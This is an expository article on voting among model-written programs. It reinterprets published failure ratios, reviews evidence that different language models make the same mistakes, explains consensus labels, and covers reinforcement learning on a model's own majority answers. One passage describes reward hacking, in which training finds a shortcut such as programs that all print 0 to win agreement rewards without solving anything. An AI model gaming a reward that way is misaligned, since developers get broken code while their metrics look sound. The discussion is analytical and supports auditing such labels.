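In an earlier example, one programmer in a hundred made a mistake that affected 1% of inputs, and pairing made failures 100 times rarer although the faulty programs did not differ. More generally, suppose a fraction f of the programs in a pool is faulty, and all the faulty programs fail on the same share s of the tests. A random program then fails with probability f × s, and a random pair fails with probability f² × s. The ratio is

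(f × s) / (f² × s) = 1/f.

The ratio therefore grows without limit as faulty programs become rarer.

For 3n+1, Almeida and colleagues report a ratio of roughly 1,900 for human programs at an average failure rate of 10⁻⁷. If every faulty program failed on the same one of the 5,000 tests and no others, f would be 10⁻⁷ × 5,000, or 1 in 2,000. The ratio would then be 2,000, close to the reported figure, even with no diversity among the failures.

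At the same failure rate, the ratio for model-written programs was about 11,500, but this may reflect the size of the pool rather than an advantage of the models. When only one faulty program remains in a pool of N, f is 1/N and the ratio is N. Several of the published ratios almost exactly match the number of perfect programs.

| Pool | Perfect programs | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, models | 11,503 | about 11,500 |
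| Factors and Factorials, models | 1,205 | 1,206 |
| Factors and Factorials, models, C only | 383 | 384 |
| Factors and Factorials, people, C only | 896 | 897 |

In these pools, the only pair that can fail is apparently the last faulty program paired with itself. The ratio therefore depends on how many perfect programs the researchers had collected and does not measure whether different programs fail together. The human lead on Factors and Factorials has the same explanation, since that pool contained 2,091 perfect programs and had a ratio of 2,093.

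Pools with the same average failure rate can also have very different ratios. If 1 program in 1,000 fails on 10% of inputs, the average failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the ratio is at least 1,000. The earlier example had the same average but a ratio of only 100. A pool with a few very faulty programs therefore looks more diverse than one with many slightly faulty programs.

Results better than independence predicts need similar caution. Littlewood and Miller's covariance model allows for them when two groups of programs tend to fail on different inputs. But after heavy trimming, each group may contain only a few faulty programs. If each had one, and the two failed on different tests, no mixed pair would fail and the ratio would be infinite. On 3n+1, pairing human programs with programs from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gave a ratio of more than 2.9 million at a failure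 rate of 10⁻⁵. That is 29 times what independence predicts. The researchers call this figure deceptive and say that the human program supplies almost all of the pair's reliability.

### What the complete pools show

Almeida and colleagues also studied temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word, using pools from which they had removed only the programs that failed every test. The highest of the five temperatures gave the best results, with pairs of model-written programs failing 3.5 times less often than single programs on 3n+1 and 4.7 times less often on Factovisors. A higher temperature also produced fewer usable programs, and on Factovisors the number fell from 3,723 to 1,964.

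Pairing a model's program with a human one gave ratios of about 2.3 for 3n+1, 8.2 for Factors and Factorials and 15.2 for Factovisors, whatever the temperature. The researchers suggest that a fixed distance separates human failures from those of models. A simpler explanation is that, if the ratio compares the pair with the model's program alone, it depends only on how often the human program also fails when the model's program does. A ratio of 2.3 would then mean that the human program fails in 43% of those cases. On 3n+1, human programs failed about 43% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, so they would produce this ratio if the models' failures fell mostly on those tests.

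Those tests were probably hard because many programmers assumed that the smaller of the two input numbers would come first. Each test gives the program a first number between 1 and 100 and a second between 1 and 50, and the first is larger in 3,725 of the 5,000 combinations.

Programs from open-weight models also often failed the same 3,725 tests, while programs from commercial models failed them only about 2.5% of the time. The commercial models' programs would therefore be useful in a vote alongside human-written ones, but they may have passed these tests because the models were trained on programs and discussions for similar problems. Almeida and colleagues note that such material has been online for years. The models might not have this advantage on a new problem.

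In Factors and Factorials, most models made a mistake that people avoided. The researchers called a test hard if more than 20% of programs failed it. Of the 99 tests, 98 were hard for commercial models and all 99 were hard for open-weight models, but only four were hard for people. The researchers suspect that many of the models' programs did the arithmetic correctly but printed the result in the wrong format.

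Of the 6,385 usable model-written programs for this problem, 81% failed at least one test. If they had all failed on the same tests, the ratio would be 1/0.81, or about 1.2. The ratio for pairs of model-written programs was about 1.15 at every temperature. After trimming, programs for the same problem had a ratio of 1,206. Someone who generates two programs and uses them without trimming should expect a ratio closer to 1.15. A stricter acceptance test would help far more than a second program here, since the study accepted any program that passed at least one test.

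### Whether stronger models fail more alike

Nogueira and colleagues found some evidence that stronger models make more varied mistakes, which would make voting among them more useful as models improve. Failures overlapped less between strong models and others than between weak models, whose overlap scores reached 2.40. Weak models often shared simple mistakes. On one problem, 254 programs used a slow method that ran out of time on large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none.

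Two large studies of multiple-choice questions, however, suggest that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for models sharing a company or architecture.

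Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure of similarity on 130 models. They took the probability that two models choose the same option, subtracted the agreement expected by chance given the models' accuracy, and divided this excess by its largest possible value. More accurate models were more similar, even though they compared only models from different developers.

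These findings don't necessarily mean that stronger models have become more alike. As models improve, they stop making easy mistakes, and the questions they still get wrong may be those with one especially tempting wrong answer. Suppose models err independently on each question, and 10% of questions have a tempting answer that every model that errs picks. On the other questions, errors spread evenly over three wrong options.

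| | Weak models | Strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error on a tempting question | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of error on another question | 30% | 5% |
| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 63% | 94% |
| Same wrong answer, over all questions | 9.1% | 2.6% |

When strong models are wrong together, they give the same wrong answer far more often than weaker models do, but they share wrong answers much less often overall. Van der Meulen saw a similar pattern in human-written programs, where failures became more correlated as reliability rose but pairs remained much better than single programs. Errors in the answer key could also make strong models appear to share wrong answers, because accurate models would agree on the right answer and the study would count them all as wrong.

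Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained their result and found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out the effect of tempting wrong answers, since a hard question may not have one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for tempting answers more directly. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question attracted a particular wrong answer. The pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

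The researchers also found a way to choose models whose errors overlap less. They compressed pairs of models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts, separately and together, to measure how many patterns the two models shared beyond similar character frequencies. Excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way improves a vote, and the study did not include programs.

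Results from other tasks are mixed. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, since an event that surprises one forecaster tends to surprise the others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used only 62 questions, reports a correlation of 0.12 between the errors of its two best models, Claude and Gemini, but an average of 0.90 among a group of weaker ones.

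The evidence from programs, which is more relevant to N-version programming, suggests that strong models avoid some mistakes that weaker models share, but not that the strong models' remaining failures are independent. When the 1986 experiment was repeated with models, those from competing companies used the same wrong circle.

Neither July study answers this question for the best current models. Nogueira and colleagues say they left out the largest systems, partly because of cost. Their newest models included Claude 4.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS. Almeida and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro but no Claude models. Neither study included GPT-5.6, and both appeared before GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Old contest problems may be too easy for comparing how these newer models fail. On 3n+1, 95.5% of the usable programs from commercial models passed all 5,000 tests, which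 leaves few failures to compare.

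## Agreement among model-written programs as a source of test answers and training rewards

Contest problems usually come with tests that people have written and checked, but most programming tasks don't. Training a model to write code also requires correct outputs for far more inputs than people can work out by hand. Some researchers therefore have a model write several programs for each task and treat the most common output as correct.

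### From a vote to a label

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, describe one version of the procedure.

1. The model reads the problem and writes ten test inputs, one at a time. Each must obey the problem's limits and differ in structure from the inputs before it. Nobody supplies the correct outputs.
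2. The model writes sixteen programs that try to solve the problem.
3. A computer runs all sixteen on each of these inputs, and on the example inputs in the problem statement, and finds the commonest output for each. A program that crashes or runs out of time on an input has no vote there.
4. Each program's score is the share of inputs on which it gave the commonest output.

The most common output is a *consensus label*, an expected answer that comes from a vote rather than a trusted source. A tester can store it and check later programs against it. A developer training a model can use the score in step 4 as a reward.

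In one example, the programs had to count the arrays that meet certain conditions. Seven of the sixteen gave the correct answer, 2. Four answered 3, three answered 0 and two answered 1. The correct answer won with fewer than half of the votes because the other nine programs were split among three wrong answers.

DeepMind's AlphaCode used this kind of agreement in 2022 to choose which programs to submit to contests. It generated a huge number of candidates, discarded those that failed the example tests, and ran the rest on generated inputs. It then grouped the programs that gave the same outputs and submitted programs from the largest groups.

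CodeT, from the same year, had the model write both test inputs and expected outputs. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and picks the group with the strongest consensus (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *ZeroCoder*). CodeT measures consensus by multiplying the number of programs in the group by the number of tests they pass. A group of ten programs that pass five tests (a score of 50) therefore beats a group of three that pass twelve (36).

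### How often the majority is right

Consensus labels require computing time but no human answers, and they filter out mistakes that few programs share. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for them in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*. They had a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, write 64 programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. A single program solved 30.8% of the problems on average. Choosing the program whose outputs best matched those of the others raised this to 41.2%.

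At least one of the 64 programs was right on 48.9% of the problems, so voting achieved more than half of the improvement possible with a perfect judge. Voting needed no second model to judge the programs, and 32 programs per problem were enough for it to solve more than 40% of the problems.

However, the researchers ran the programs on the benchmark's own test inputs, which are meant to expose mistakes, whereas a model working alone has to write its own tests. When Xu and colleagues applied CodeT's rule to 32 programs from a closely related model, the success rate rose only from 26.0% to 29.1%, although at least one program was correct on 35.9% of the problems. The two studies also used different selection rules, so the quality of the tests may not explain the whole difference.

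Xu and colleagues also checked how well agreement predicts correctness, with hidden tests that were not used in the vote. The table shows how many programs from two models failed those tests.

| Share of inputs on which a program gave the commonest output | Failed, Qwen3-4B | Failed, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| half or fewer | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| at least 90% | 50.7% | 54.6% |
| all | 44.2% | 51.9% |

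Full agreement roughly doubled the chance that a program was right, but around half of the programs with a perfect score were still wrong, compared with about 74% of all programs from either model. More test inputs would not have helped much. A correct program had about a 79% chance of outscoring an incorrect one with ten generated inputs and an 80% chance with twenty, counting ties as half.

Some incorrect programs got perfect scores because the generated inputs didn't expose their mistakes. One problem asked for the sum 1 + N + N² + … + Nᴹ, or "inf" if the sum exceeded a billion. All sixteen programs agreed on all ten generated inputs. But for N = 2 and M = 29, two of them printed the sum, 1,073,741,823, instead of "inf". The majority would have given the right answer, but the model never generated that input. The instructions also asked for moderate input sizes when a problem allowed very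 large ones, so a program too slow for the largest inputs could still get a perfect score.

When the majority is wrong, the label is wrong and any correct program counts as faulty. Choosing better inputs doesn't help. About 8% of the low-scoring programs in the table passed the hidden tests. In the repeat of the 1986 experiment, most of the groups of three whose vote failed on the shared inputs contained one correct program, which a consensus label would normally have marked as wrong.

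### Disagreement as a lower limit on error

Disagreement between programs is firmer evidence than agreement. If an input has only one right answer and two programs give different outputs, at least one of them is wrong. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to estimate how often a model's programs fail.

For a given task, let E be the probability that a randomly generated program gives a wrong output on a random input. Let I, which they call *incoherence*, be the probability that two separately generated programs give different outputs. The outputs can differ only if at least one program is wrong. Each is wrong with probability E, so the probability that at least one is wrong cannot exceed E + E. Therefore

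I ≤ 2E, or E ≥ I/2.

If pairs of programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the average program is wrong on at least 5%, whether or not the programs fail independently. This bound requires each input to have a single right answer, so it can't be applied directly to a problem like finding one of several equally short routes.

There is no corresponding upper limit. Suppose every program gives the same wrong output on a share e of the inputs and is right on the rest. The programs never disagree, so I is 0, but E equals e, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

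Partial disagreement can be ambiguous too. If the output is yes or no and a share θ of programs get an input wrong, two programs chosen at random disagree on it with probability 2θ(1 − θ). This probability is 0.18 whether 10% or 90% of the programs are wrong.

The lower limit is close to the true error rate when mistakes are rare and seldom fall on the same inputs. If each program independently has a 1% chance of failing on every input and wrong outputs never match, pairs disagree on 1.99% of inputs, and the limit is half of that, 0.995%.

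Valentin and colleagues tested the measure on two collections of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. Sixteen models each wrote ten programs per task. The researchers ran these programs on 1,000 generated inputs and compared them with a reference program. The table gives averages over the models.

| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 30% | 11% |
| Disagreement between two programs | 12% | 6% |
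| Tasks with errors on which programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| Wrong outputs on tasks with no disagreement | 19% | 5% |

The programs disagreed on about two-thirds of the tasks with errors. The disagreement rates imply error rates of at least 6% and 3%, but the actual rates were about five and four times as high. On MBPP, programs were wrong on nearly a fifth of the inputs even for tasks where the researchers saw no disagreement. Some of these errors may come from ambiguous task descriptions, with the programs following one reading and the reference program another.

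In further tests with GPT-4o, adding programs helped much more than adding inputs. Two programs per task revealed 40% of the MBPP tasks with errors, ten revealed 72%, and fifty revealed 81%. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 raised the share only from 68% to 74%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased the share from 54% to 81%, presumably because the programs became more varied.

The researchers also ranked the sixteen models by how many tasks showed disagreement. This ranking had correlations of 0.92 and 0.94 with one based on the reference programs. They concluded that ranking models by disagreement could reliably replace a comparison based on correct answers.

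Ranking models by how often their own programs disagree is reasonable for a rough comparison, as long as programs from each model share mistakes to a similar extent. Small differences are less trustworthy. On MBPP, Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs disagreed less often than GPT-4o's (10.0% against 11.2%) but were wrong more often (29.6% against 27.7%). Training a model to agree with itself could also raise its rank without making its programs any better.

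### Training a model on its own majority

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a problem, receives a reward for each, and adjusts so that highly rewarded attempts become more likely. Test-time reinforcement learning, introduced for mathematics in 2025, rewards an attempt if its answer matches the model's majority answer, without using the correct answers.

A wrong label does limited harm if the mistakes are scattered. Suppose all sixteen attempts at a problem are wrong, and the most common answer, which becomes the label, appears three times. Three attempts are wrongly rewarded, but the other thirteen correctly receive no reward. If twelve attempts share one wrong answer, all twelve are rewarded, only four correctly receive nothing, and training makes the shared mistake more likely.

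More attempts don't correct such a label. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for problems with two possible answers, additional attempts make a wrong majority more likely if the model is wrong more than half the time.

Even so, training on the majority answer often works. Wang and colleagues tried the original method with five small models on six sets of mathematics and knowledge questions. They reported that accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations, fell in four, and collapsed during training in three. In two of the last three, the model had been right less than 1% of the time before training.

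One of the collapsed cases involved Qwen2.5-1.5B and AIME25, a set of 30 hard competition problems. As training went on, the share of attempts that gave the most common answer rose to nearly 100%. The labels remained almost entirely wrong, and the model's accuracy fell to zero.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that every reward based on a model's own confidence, or on agreement among its answers, strengthens what the model already prefers. This helps if its preferred answers tend to be right. In their experiments, accuracy rose early in training and later fell, and when it fell depended mainly on the model. Accuracy did not collapse when models trained on small sets of problems, even if the majority answer to every problem was initially wrong.

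*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers an explanation for the effect of training set size. A change that affects all answers alike, such as a preference for a particular number, can earn rewards on every problem at once, whereas learning something about one problem earns rewards only on that problem. Training on more problems therefore strengthens the incentive to take a shortcut that produces agreement without solving anything. In programming, the extreme case would be a model whose programs always print 0, since they would agree perfectly.

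Earlier work cited in the paper found that training was stable with up to 128 problems, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to such shortcuts. These numbers are not fixed limits, because the paper also describes an opposing effect that can stop additional data from causing collapse.

The evidence for programs is mixed. The table compares LiveCodeBench results before and after training. The last column gives the share of problems solved in at least one of 64 attempts (Launer and colleagues) or 16 attempts (Xu and colleagues).

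| Study | Training signal | Single attempt | At least one of several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launer and colleagues | reward for matching the majority | 30.8% → 36.9% | 48.9% → 45.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | score for agreement | 26.0% → 27.8% | 34.4% → 30.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | mainly penalties for low agreement | 26.0% → 36.7% | 34.4% → 46.3% |

In the first two rows, the models solved more problems after training when they had one attempt, but fewer when they had several. Launer and colleagues concluded that their model had mostly learned to produce in one attempt what a vote would have chosen. Voting among its programs solved 40.5% of the problems after training, down from 41.2% before. They attributed the lack of further progress to the tendency of the model's programs to agree on wrong solutions.

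The fall from 48.9% to 45.0% is within the margin of error, although all four training setups produced a fall. Xu and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They repeated their training three times, and the share of problems solved within sixteen attempts fell to 29.5% on average, far more than the variation between runs.

The third row shows that agreement can still be a useful training signal. Xu and colleagues ranked each group of sixteen programs by score and ignored the top eight, so a popular mistake earned no reward. They then made programs like the bottom eight less likely. More than 90% of low-scoring programs were wrong, so the penalties usually fell on wrong programs. They also limited how random the model's choices could become, and a similar method that penalised low scores without this limit soon collapsed.

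The method did better than training on the contest's public tests, which have correct outputs but miss some mistakes. It also raised the average success rate of a single attempt from 13.8% to 25.4% on three other collections of contest problems. However, it still penalizes a correct program that is in a small minority.

Fan and colleagues trained models to write both programs and tests. They rewarded tests for agreeing with the programs selected by the vote and for catching deliberately altered copies of those programs, which discouraged the models from writing tests that any program would pass. Training without any correct answers improved one model's code generation by up to 14.5% relative to its starting level.

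But the fixed rules for selecting programs became less accurate as the model changed. When the researchers used ten examples with known answers to recalibrate the selection during training, the gain rose to 21.6%, close to the gain from training with correct answers.

### Auditing the answers on which programs agree

Developers who use consensus labels should first try to make shared mistakes rarer, and it makes sense to start by changing the model. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* found that this helps much more than changing the prompt. But different models can still share a mistake, so somebody has to check the answers the programs agree on.

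Answers that model-written programs agree on should be checked against a different kind of evidence, because another model-written program may contain the same mistake. A trusted existing program is a good choice if there is one. Otherwise, a slow program that tries every possibility can supply the answers for small inputs.

*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes a way to produce test answers when no reference program exists. A language model writes a slow program that calculates the expected outputs, ten generators that produce difficult inputs, and a validator that checks whether the inputs are allowed. One further test checks only that a program produces an output before time runs out. The slow program may reflect the same misreading of the problem as the other programs, but it is less likely to contain the mistakes that come with clever shortcuts because it doesn't use them.

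Checking a property is enough to verify some answers. For example, measuring each point's distance from a suitable centre can prove that three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, no matter how many programs with the circle mistake return the wrong answer.

Checking a random sample puts a limit on how many agreed answers are wrong. If a share q of them is wrong, the probability that n random checks find no error is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 300 checks, this probability is 5% when

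q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If 300 checks find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the agreed answers are wrong. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free checks. If the 300 checks find one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and if they find three, to about 2.6%.

Valentin and colleagues use the same formula for comparisons between generated programs. If 299 random comparisons show no disagreement, the disagreement rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't measure how often the programs are wrong together, so it can't replace an audit against other evidence.

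The 1% limit assumes that the check catches every wrong answer in the sample. If it catches only half of them, finding no errors in 300 answers supports a limit of about 2%. The sample must also be random. Thirty answers from each of ten problems are weaker evidence than one answer from each of 300 problems, because wrong answers tend to cluster on particular problems.

When each problem has many labels, a 1% label error rate can affect far more than 1% of problems. If each problem has twenty labels and the errors are scattered at random, about 18% of problems contain at least one wrong label. A correct program would fail the tests for those problems.

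A random audit can also miss errors on hard inputs. In the earlier example, where 1% of inputs are hard, an audit of 300 answers on which three programs agree would include fewer than one from a hard input on average, and about half of such audits would find no errors. But checking ten agreed answers from hard inputs would almost certainly find an error, because most of those answers are wrong.

Developers should therefore separately audit hard inputs such as values near a threshold, coincident points and the largest permitted sizes. To support a claim that the error rate for one of these groups is at most 1%, they need about 300 error-free checks from that group.

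If the labels serve as training rewards, developers also have to repeat the audit as the model changes. In the AIME25 run, agreement kept rising while nearly all the labels were wrong, so a developer watching only agreement would have thought training was going well.
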